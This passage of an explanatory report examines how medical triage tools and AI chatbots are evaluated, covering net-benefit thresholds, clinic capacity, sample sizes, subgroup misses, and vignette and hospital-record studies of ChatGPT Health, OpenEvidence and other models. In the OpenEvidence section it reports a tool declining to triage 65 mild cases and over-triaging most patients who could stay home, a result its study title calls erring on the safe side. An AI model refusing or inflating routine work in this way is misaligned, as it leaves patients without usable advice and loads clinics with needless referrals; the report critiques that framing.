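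Suppose again that 10,000 people are screened and 100 of them are ill. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 90 cases and makes 990 needless referrals. A more cautious tool, with 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity, finds 97 cases and makes 2,475 needless referrals. It finds seven more cases but makes 1,485 more needless referrals, or about 212 for each additional case. The table compares these tools with the earlier example's tool, which missed half of the ill patients, and with referring nobody or everybody.

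| Policy | Cases found | Needless referrals | Net benefit if a miss is as bad as 10 needless referrals | … as 50 | … as 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99% | 50 | 99 | 40.1 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 90 | 990 | −9.0 | 70.2 | 86.7 |
| Sensitivity 97%, specificity 75% | 97 | 2,475 | −150.5 | 47.5 | 88.8 |
| Refer everybody | 100 | 9,900 | −890.0 | −98.0 | 67.0 |

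The 90% tool is the best choice if one missed case is as bad as about 22 to 212 needless referrals. Above 212, the cautious tool is better, and above 2,475, it is better to refer everybody without screening. If a miss is only as bad as 10 needless referrals, both of the more sensitive tools do more harm than referring nobody, and the tool that misses half of the ill patients is the best choice. Giving misses so little weight would be absurd for appendicitis but might suit a condition that heals by itself and needs an unpleasant test to confirm.

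*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests finding the exchange rate by asking doctors a question such as how many patients they would biopsy to find one cancer. The answers are subjective, so researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds (a decision curve), and readers can look up the result for the threshold they would choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 performance measures and recommends that every study report a few of them, including a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit.

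### When the clinic is full

The calculation so far treats each needless referral as a fixed harm to the person referred. In a full clinic, a needless referral also delays everyone behind that person in the queue.

Suppose the 10,000 people are screened every month and the clinic can see 1,500 of those referred. The 90% tool refers 1,080 people, so the clinic sees all 90 true cases among them within the month. The cautious tool refers 2,572 people, including 97 true cases, seven more than the 90% tool. If the clinic cannot tell which of them are ill, it will see only about 57 of the 97 in the first month. The queue then grows by 1,072 people a month, and by the end of the third month a newly referred patient waits more than two months. Moore and colleagues cite a modelling study in which a two-month delay cut one-year survival from bowel cancer by 6.6% to 10.7%, depending on age.

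Urgent referrals to British skin clinics for suspected cancer rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20, and NICE reports that only 6% of such referrals turn out to be cancer. Thomas and colleagues say that hospitals have often cancelled routine clinics to make room for urgent ones. About a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, so some of the patients whose appointments were cancelled had melanoma.

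As a clinic fills, *H* rises and the threshold should rise with it, unless the service adds appointments or can see the most likely cases first. Software could also fill clinics faster than a written guideline does. Moore and colleagues estimated that about 20% more patients met the 3% rule than GPs referred, partly because GPs use their own judgement about individual patients. A program that applied the rule to every record would refer those patients too.

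### Who sets the weights

When asked, patients want a lower threshold for investigation than the guideline's. In *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues gave 3,469 people at English general practices descriptions of symptoms with a stated cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. In the first case they were given, 88% chose to be investigated, and across the three cancers studied there was no strong evidence that a higher risk made people more willing. The choice was hypothetical, so participants did not have to spend time in a waiting room, and they had no reason to consider other patients whom their tests would delay.

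A clinic has the opposite bias, because its staff see the needless referrals and rarely hear about the misses. A supplier may not know how long the local queue is, yet its product's default setting will apply if nobody chooses another. The weights are a judgement about how much harm to different people should count, and more thorough software testing won't settle it. The best choice to make that judgement is a public body that hears from both patients and clinicians and publishes its figure, as NICE did with the 3%.

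Such a body can still get the process wrong. When a NICE committee assessed DERM, its lay members worried about using the tool without a clinician's review, because a missed skin cancer can kill. Others then challenged its conclusions, and a panel decided the committee's discussion had not followed NICE's framework for weighing benefits and risks.

A published threshold should also allow for differences between patients. Vickers and colleagues note that a patient with school-age children might want a biopsy at a very low risk of cancer, while an older patient has less to gain from early detection. A triage tool cannot ask every patient to state an exchange rate between missed cases and unnecessary referrals, but it can let a worried patient request an appointment after it has advised self-care.

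### A fixed floor, or no worse than present care

Once a service has chosen its weights, it needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a tool. One kind of rule sets an absolute minimum, for example for sensitivity. DERM's makers set its thresholds to reach a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread and kill, and at least 90% for basal cell carcinoma, which rarely does.

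The minimum sensitivity was lower for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to work without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system found 173 of 198 cases, and its sensitivity after statistical adjustment was 87.2%, above the target. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so its true sensitivity might be below 85%.

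Allowing up to 15% of cases to be missed is less strict than the targets for skin cancer, but patients with diabetes are due another eye check within a year, and the system found 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was under threat. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

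Those figures are the main argument for the other kind of rule, which requires only that a tool be no worse than present care. A floor of 95% would have kept IDx-DR out of use and left patients with examinations that missed more disease. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye checks. If half attend and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of the disease in those who do, the service finds about 37% of all cases. A camera in a GP's surgery with a sensitivity of 87% would match that if it reached 42% of patients.

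Present care can be a poor standard, though. A model that only had to match the triage nurses in northern California could miss a third of the sickest people in the waiting room. Two screens with the same number of misses may also miss different people. And a widely used model will miss the same kinds of cases in every clinic that installs it, while doctors vary in what they miss.

It is also difficult to show that a tool is no worse than clinicians. In one of the two studies that the NICE committee used to compare DERM with dermatologists, DERM had a sensitivity of 94%, and dermatologists reading photographs had a sensitivity of 97%. The confidence intervals overlapped, and the committee agreed that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. But a fall from 97% to 94% would double the number of missed cancers, and overlapping intervals in a small study cannot rule that out. NICE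 acknowledged that neither study had tested for equivalence. To do so properly, researchers must set the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity in advance and then show that the true loss is smaller.

A service can apply both rules, and the quality of existing care determines which is stricter. The comparison with existing care is stricter than the 95% floor for skin cancer, because dermatologists find nearly every case, but the floor is stricter for diabetic eye disease.

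Under either rule, the service should check the result on its own patients. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a Korean company's software read 6,904 retinal photographs, and ophthalmologists' readings counted only for those it did not clear. The company had set the thresholds on other data, aiming for a sensitivity of 99%. For diabetic retinopathy, the combined process found 88.4% of cases, compared with 91.7% when ophthalmologists read everything. The difference came only from cases that the ophthalmologists had caught and the software had cleared, so the software must have missed at least 3.3% of cases, over three times the 1% its target allowed. The study excluded images on which the reference readers disagreed, so the gap might be different with those borderline cases included.

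Raising the target to 99.5% cut the loss for diabetic retinopathy to about one percentage point, while the share of images needing a human reader rose only from about 7–8% to 8–9%. For age-related macular degeneration, the same change added more reading and recovered few cases. A service may therefore need a different target for each disease.

### How many cases it takes to prove a low miss rate

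Four of the chatbots in the urology study missed none of 25 emergencies. If a model's true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* separate cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With 25 cases and a miss rate of 11%, that chance is still about 5%, so a perfect score on 25 cases cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 300 cases lowers the limit to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.

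One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a good model, with a true miss rate of 0.5%, has a 78% chance of missing at least one case in 300, so it would usually fail a test that allows no misses. To show that such a model misses fewer than 1% of cases, researchers need a much larger sample and a rule that allows a few misses.

Only true cases count towards these totals. At a prevalence of 1%, researchers must screen about 30,000 people to include 300 who have the disease, and must then determine which of the people the tool cleared have it. They can reduce this work by recruiting people who are more likely to have the disease, as Abràmoff and colleagues did for 101 of their 198 cases. But patients recruited this way may be sicker than those an ordinary clinic sees, which would make their disease easier to detect.

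Comparing a model with current care requires even more cases. Suppose both have a true sensitivity of 95% and researchers test them on separate groups of patients. The researchers need about 830 true cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the model is no more than three percentage points worse, and about 7,500 in each group for a margin of one point. Testing both on the same patients usually reduces the number needed, because the comparison then depends on the cases where they differ.

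Running the same cases again does not help much. The urology study had 75 replies per model, three for each emergency. Treating those as 75 separate cases would lower the limit from 11% to about 4%, but the model has still met only 25 patients. If it understands a twisted testicle, it will probably answer correctly all three times, and the two extra answers reveal nothing about a kidney infection. For *k* runs of each of *n* cases, the effective number of cases is

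*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same case. With a correlation of 0.8, the 75 replies are worth about 29 cases.

In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested AEYE-DS, a newer autonomous system for diabetic eye disease. Most of them work for its maker. They measured repeatability by having operators photograph about 20 people 12 times each, and measured accuracy in separate trials with one result per patient. In the first trial, the sensitivity of 93% appears to rest on 53 of 57 cases, so the confidence interval was wide, from 83% to 97%, but its lower end was still above the trial's goal of 82%.

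### Subgroups

A screening tool can meet its overall sensitivity target while missing many of the cancers in one group of patients. Suppose a tool finds 882 of 900 cancers in one group (98%) and 70 of 100 in a smaller group (70%). Its overall sensitivity is 95.2%, enough to pass a 95% floor. The smaller group has a tenth of the cancers but 30 of the 48 misses.

Researchers often cannot tell whether this is happening because the smaller group has too few cases. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest of six skin types. Only one was a confirmed skin cancer, a basal cell carcinoma, and DERM referred it correctly. By the same arithmetic, one correct referral out of one cancer is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. Later data from the company showed no missed cancers in these patients, but the NICE committee judged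 that there were still too few cases and recommended that a clinician review DERM's decisions for people with black or brown skin.

Waiting for more data could take a long time. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses. To collect 300 cancers from Black and Asian patients, researchers would need more than 60,000 patients diagnosed with skin cancer, unless they recruited specifically from these groups or worked with countries that have more such patients.

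Comparing the tool with present care could set too low a standard for these patients. DERM's makers told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate at assessing skin lesions in people from these ethnic groups, and that these patients more often end up on non-urgent waiting lists. A tool could match present care and still miss many of their cancers, so a service needs an absolute minimum standard for each group as well as for the whole population.

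## Tests on written cases: the dispute over missed emergencies

Once a service has decided how many missed cases it can accept, it has to find out how many its model misses. Vignettes are the quickest way to estimate this, because researchers can write as many emergencies as they need and agree on the right answers beforehand. In February 2026, a vignette study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Other researchers have since run the same vignettes through other models and found under-triage rates between 12.5% and 50%, partly depending on how the models had to answer.

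### Sixty vignettes and 960 answers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They had written 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. Each scenario had two versions, making 60 vignettes in total. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.

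The team ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, each in a new conversation, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance.

Every prompt required a short explanation, a confidence percentage and exactly one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Each prompt also required the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

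Three physicians on the research team set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. For 30 vignettes, which they called clear cases, they accepted only one letter. For the other 30, the edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The results for the clear cases were:

| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
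| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale. In the mildest cases, where patients could stay at home, it advised more urgent care than needed in 95.3% of responses without measurements and 34.4% with them. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly reported that 64.8% of these patients were told to seek immediate care. That figure counts every answer more urgent than staying at home, including advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks.

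### Where the 52% comes from

The headline figure, 33 missed emergencies in 64 responses, comes from only four vignettes based on two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook cases: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for all four.

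| Scenario | Missed, with measurements | Missed, symptoms only | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The miss rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included. Pooling all six scenarios gives 17%, and leaving out asthma as well would reduce it to 3%. The team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI might have updated the model in between.

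The asthma patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean that the patient is tiring and no longer breathing enough. ChatGPT Health's explanations included such warning signs, followed by reasons for reassurance, such as that the patient could still speak in full sentences. For ketoacidosis, some explanations named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model handled classic presentations well but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was progressing. This is plausible and fits borderline patients whose illness is still developing, but two scenarios are too few to establish it.

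In the published peer-review file, one reviewer raised a related objection. The changes to race, gender and circumstances had made little difference to most answers, so the reviewer argued that the team had not really tested the model 960 times. Judging from the spread in the table, answers to variants of the same vignette had a correlation of roughly 0.6. By the formula for repeated runs, the 64 emergency responses would then be equivalent to about six separate cases, and missing three out of six is compatible with a true miss rate from 12% to 88%. The researchers accepted that the sample was small, but replied that the failures they had found were unambiguous and could harm patients.

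The reviewer also compared the model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Confidence averaged 79.3% on correct answers and 76.1% on wrong ones. Within the same vignette, it did not predict which answers were wrong, so a service could not have relied on it to choose cases for review.

### Edge cases and a relative's reassurance

Twelve of the scenarios were edge cases between C and D, including suspected appendicitis and a bleeding stomach. Either letter counted as correct, and 382 of ChatGPT Health's 384 responses (99.5%) gave one of them. This shows that it almost never told these patients to wait for weeks, but not how well it separates a patient who needs an ambulance from one who can wait until tomorrow. A model that answered C to everything would have scored 100% on these cases while missing every true emergency in the study.

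A friend's or relative's reassurance did affect the edge cases. The model's answer differed from its answer to the baseline variant of the same vignette in 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) with the reassurance and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. Some of the eight may reflect ordinary variation between runs, since the team ran each variant only once. The 40 changes went in both directions, 21 of them towards less urgent care. Digital Health greatly overstated the effect by reporting that most recommendations became less urgent when family or friends minimised the symptoms.

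For clear cases, the remark made no significant difference to under-triage. Race, gender and obstacles to care made no significant difference either, although the researchers warned that their data could not rule out a meaningful disadvantage for Black patients.

### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner that directs users to a suicide and crisis line. In the main test, it appeared in all 16 responses about a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, but in none of the 16 when the same patient's message also included normal laboratory results. This was worrying because blood tests are almost no use in assessing suicide risk. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the team extended the test to seven scenarios, each with and without measurements.

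The banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 vignettes, and in 41 of 224 responses overall. For one patient with suicidal thoughts but no identified method, it appeared in 23 of 32 responses. It never appeared for two patients who had identified a method.

*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, quotes a senior author who called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support only the weaker claim that the alerts did not consistently track risk. The banner appeared in 17% of responses about patients with a method in mind, 24% for patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% for the one patient with only a passive wish to die. Most of the difference between the first two figures comes from one scenario in each group. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that they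 had found no systematic relationship with severity. An unpredictable banner is still a problem, because neither users nor clinicians can tell when to rely on it.

### One letter or free text

Reviewers had also pointed out that patients do not ask a chatbot for a single-letter answer. The researchers acknowledged this limitation but did not test other prompts. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested other prompts on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

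They first submitted an asthma case of their own 25 times in each format. When it had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three models recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An early version of the paper attributed the triage failures to the format based on these results.

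The revised paper changes that conclusion after adding a test on the original 60 vignettes. The researchers rewrote each vignette in words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. Six models then answered the original and rewritten versions, either with a letter or in free text. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting all the free-text answers into letters. The table gives overall accuracy, followed by the under-triage rate across responses to the four emergency vignettes.

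| | Answer as one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% correct; 17% of emergencies under-triaged | 80.6% correct; 35% under-triaged |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% correct; 21% under-triaged | 78.7% correct; 50% under-triaged |

This time the models were scored as missing more emergencies when they answered freely, but much of the increase comes from reducing a conditional plan to one letter. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical reply named the likely condition and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scale has no letter for "today", so the AI judges often scored this as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency was scored as C.

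Whether such a reply is a miss depends on the patient. Someone with a ketone meter and a friend to drive them may be safe, but someone alone and confused may not carry out the plan. The clinician who audited a small sample rated 20 of 23 replies safe. That clinician also disagreed with the benchmark, choosing an answer within its accepted range in only six of 15 contested cases.

The asthma label is especially disputed. The symptoms-only vignette leaves out the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings but still has D as the only correct answer. The clinician did not think D was the only defensible choice. If C had also counted as correct for both asthma vignettes, the original study's miss rate would have been 5 of 64, or 8%.

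The format does not explain everything, though. On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six models chose D in all 12 runs when given the exact same prompt as ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health had chosen C for that variant and for 12 of the other 15 variants. According to the study log, its underlying model was GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the rerun. On this vignette at least, ChatGPT Health seems to have had a weakness that the other models did not share.

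Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because each format produced a new answer. They also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in their region.

Triage software in a general practice, unlike a chatbot used at home, usually has to put each message into a category, so a test that forces the model to choose one letter is close to real use. If the software acts only on the letter, a sensible plan in the explanation will not help. The designers could add a same-day category or let the model ask for a missing measurement before it chooses.

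### Urgency inside the model

In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the format affects the answer. They used three small open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a vignette could be an emergency.

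While the models were processing the patient's description, the probes separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.95 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance). Just before the model produced its answer letter, the figure fell to 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. So a model can carry information about urgency while it reads a case and still choose too mild an answer.

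The loss was about as large just before a free-text answer, so it cannot by itself explain why the formats give different results. A free-text answer may give the model more chances to use the description before it settles on advice. The format also affected models in different directions. With the patient's wording, the smallest model was right on 55% of cases when it chose a letter and 72% in free text, while Gemma 3 12B was right on 82% with a letter and 72% in free text. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised the smallest model's score to 70%, so much of its difficulty came from the layout of the answer key.

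These results don't prove that the models use the information the probes detected. When the researchers altered internal features linked to the format in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. A service should test a model with the exact prompt, categories and order of options that it will use with patients, because a score from another format may not apply.

### The same vignettes on OpenEvidence

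*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers, on all 960 prompts. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 12.5% of its responses to them, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. All of OpenEvidence's misses were on the symptoms-only versions, where the rate was 25%. A relative's reassurance had no detectable effect.

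For patients who could stay at home, OpenEvidence also over-triaged in 68.0% of responses, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. It declined to choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for mild or routine cases without measurements. The paper's title calls this erring on the safe side, but a clinic that followed the advice would unnecessarily see about two in three patients who could stay at home, and someone would have to handle the cases OpenEvidence declined to triage.

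Still, OpenEvidence caught far more emergencies with nearly the same over-triage of mild cases. A tool that was only more cautious would probably have over-triaged many more of them, so OpenEvidence seems better at separating ill patients from well ones on these vignettes. However, the 12.5% comes from the same two emergency scenarios as the 52% and is no more precise.

A test with more emergencies found a lower miss rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. The confidence interval is still wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same vignettes recur across chatbots.

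Much as in the asthma case, the chatbots' explanations for these misses often described a patient who was deteriorating severely, then justified a wait of a day or two because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. Their stated confidence was high for all 23 missed emergencies. Overall, though, 97% of the errors were over-triage, and the chatbots gave the right answer for only about a fifth of the patients who needed to be seen within a week.

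### What patients leave out

OpenAI objected that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that it is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people had access and that the company was still improving its safety before a wider release. The free-text results give this objection some support. In the rerun by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of free-text answers made the advice conditional on something the model did not know, and 37% included a direct question to the patient.

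But conversation brings its own problems, because the user has to decide which facts matter. In every vignette, a doctor or a model has already done this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) left that choice to 1,298 adult members of the public in the UK. They gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios to imagine experiencing at home. Some participants, chosen at random, could talk to one of three chatbots for as long as they liked. The rest used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone then named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance.

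Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying the condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

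The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, which means many participants saw a correct suggestion and did not adopt it. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

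Small differences in wording could also have serious consequences. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that only the first had written of "the worst headache I've ever had". A doctor would have asked how severe the headache was and how suddenly it began. The woman with the ache around her navel might likewise not think to mention that she could be pregnant, although a pregnancy outside the womb can cause pain like hers and is an emergency.

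Simulated patients did not reproduce these failures. When a language model played the patient, 57.3% of conversations ended with the right course of action, well above the human result, and the simulated scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A supplier that tests its product only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in conversations held between August and October 2024. OpenAI pointed out in its response that these models are now more than two years old. It says its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performs about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Newer models may also be better at asking for what a patient has left out. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether higher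 test scores would lead to better results with real users, and only another trial with people can settle that. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### From vignettes to miss rates

Vignettes are good for finding causes because researchers can change one detail, such as a relative's reassurance, and hold everything else constant. In real records, patients whose relatives reassure them differ from other patients in many ways, so the effect of the reassurance would be hard to isolate. Researchers also used vignettes to find the effects of measurements and answer formats, and to compare two products on identical patients. A clinic can use them to check whether an update has made a model worse at handling rare emergencies, without waiting for real ones to occur.

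The share of emergencies a model misses in practice depends partly on the mix of patients, which a vignette study cannot measure. Suppose a model misses 52% of slowly developing emergencies and none of the textbook ones, as in the ChatGPT Health study. It would miss about 5% of all emergencies if one in ten developed slowly, and 26% if half did. The researchers chose the mix when they wrote the cases. The proportion of emergencies that develop slowly may also differ between people who consult a chatbot and patients in an emergency department, since someone with obvious stroke symptoms is more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

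The correct answers are also less certain than a score makes them appear. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90, but they were members of the research team and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 outside clinicians to rate their psychiatric vignettes, pairs of clinicians gave the same answer only 63% of the time. Because the cases don't describe real patients, there are no later health outcomes to show who was right.

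Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rates probably understated the real ones, because real patients give less complete and less organised information. Bean's results support this. But a real patient can also answer a question, check a glucose reading or come back when the pain gets worse, and any of these could prevent a miss that a single-message test would record. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting a patient's answers in advance as a compromise, so that models can ask questions but all face the same case. That test would be fairer, but it still wouldn't measure what patients do with the advice. As of October 2026, nobody had published data on what happened to patients after they used ChatGPT Health, according to a Russian news report, *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI had opened the product to some American adults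 in July.

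## Tests on hospital and clinic records

Hospital and clinic records show which patients came to a service and, to some extent, what happened to them. To test a model, researchers remove the names from past patients' notes and have the model choose an urgency level or predict who needs admission. They then compare its answers with a reference standard. Staff have already treated these patients, so a wrong answer harms nobody, and a team can test tens of thousands of cases.

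### Staff decisions or later outcomes

The reference standard is usually either what staff decided at the time or what happened to the patient afterwards. (The NHS medication study relied on a clinician's later review instead.) These standards can give opposite verdicts on the same answer:

| Patient | Model's rating | Judged by the staff decision | Judged by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse rated low, later needed intensive care | Low | Correct | Missed case |
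| | High | False alarm | Correct |
| Nurse rated high, recovered after prompt treatment | Low | Missed case | Correct |
| | High | Correct | False alarm |

Judging a model against nurses' decisions, as in the first row, is the most dangerous method. If nurses recognised 80 of 100 critically ill patients, a model that copied them exactly would score 100% against their decisions while missing 20 patients. A better model that recognised all 100 would appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

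Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of urgency. Suppose a man arrives with crushing chest pain, doctors treat him at once, and he goes home two days later without needing intensive care. A study that counts only intensive care and death as urgent would score a model as correct for leaving him in the waiting room. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) used nurses' urgency levels instead of outcomes in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, partly for this reason. They add that admission, intensive care and death also depend on the treatment a patient gets, their other illnesses and the hospital's admission practices.

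### Agreement with triage staff

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Emergency physicians had triaged these patients on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the physicians had recorded.

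DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the physicians, with a weighted kappa of 0.467, which counts as moderate agreement. The paper's abstract reports a best accuracy of 61.7%, but its results table lists 59.4% for DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 had almost the same kappa (0.465), although it matched the physicians exactly on only 43.6% of patients. This is possible because a weighted kappa penalises one-level errors lightly. GPT-5 Instant had the lowest kappa, at 0.176.

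These figures leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that does not exist. DeepSeek gave 3,794 unusable answers, almost one in ten. Counting them as failures would reduce its exact agreement from 59% to about 54%. In a working service, somebody would have to triage those patients.

On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians had, but some still missed many ill patients. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, identifying about 75% of those admitted and 76% of those not admitted, but it would still have sent home about one in four of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

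Nedos and colleagues do not report under-triage by urgency level, but the models' choices of clinic suggest which cases were hard for them. Claude's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for eye patients and only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the most severe cases. Claude often sent shock-room patients to internal medicine. An eye complaint is usually enough to identify the right clinic, but judging severity depends on signs such as blood pressure, which the notes did not always include.

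*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on the records of 16,107 adults who had walked into a university emergency department in Germany. Agreement with the triage nurses, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only one set-up, which took the model through the decision in structured steps, reached substantial agreement, and the researchers concluded that such prompting seemed to matter more than the choice of model. The models did much worse at deciding whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice, which is closer to the question of who can safely have less care. Kappa for that decision was never above 0.30.

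Benning and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. They reported the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated across groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. The error ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident. At 0.355, answers given with 90% confidence might be correct only about 55% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the nurse's, so some of the confident errors may be the nurses' own. When the researchers repeated cases, the answers varied substantially in 23% of them.

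### Misses by urgency level

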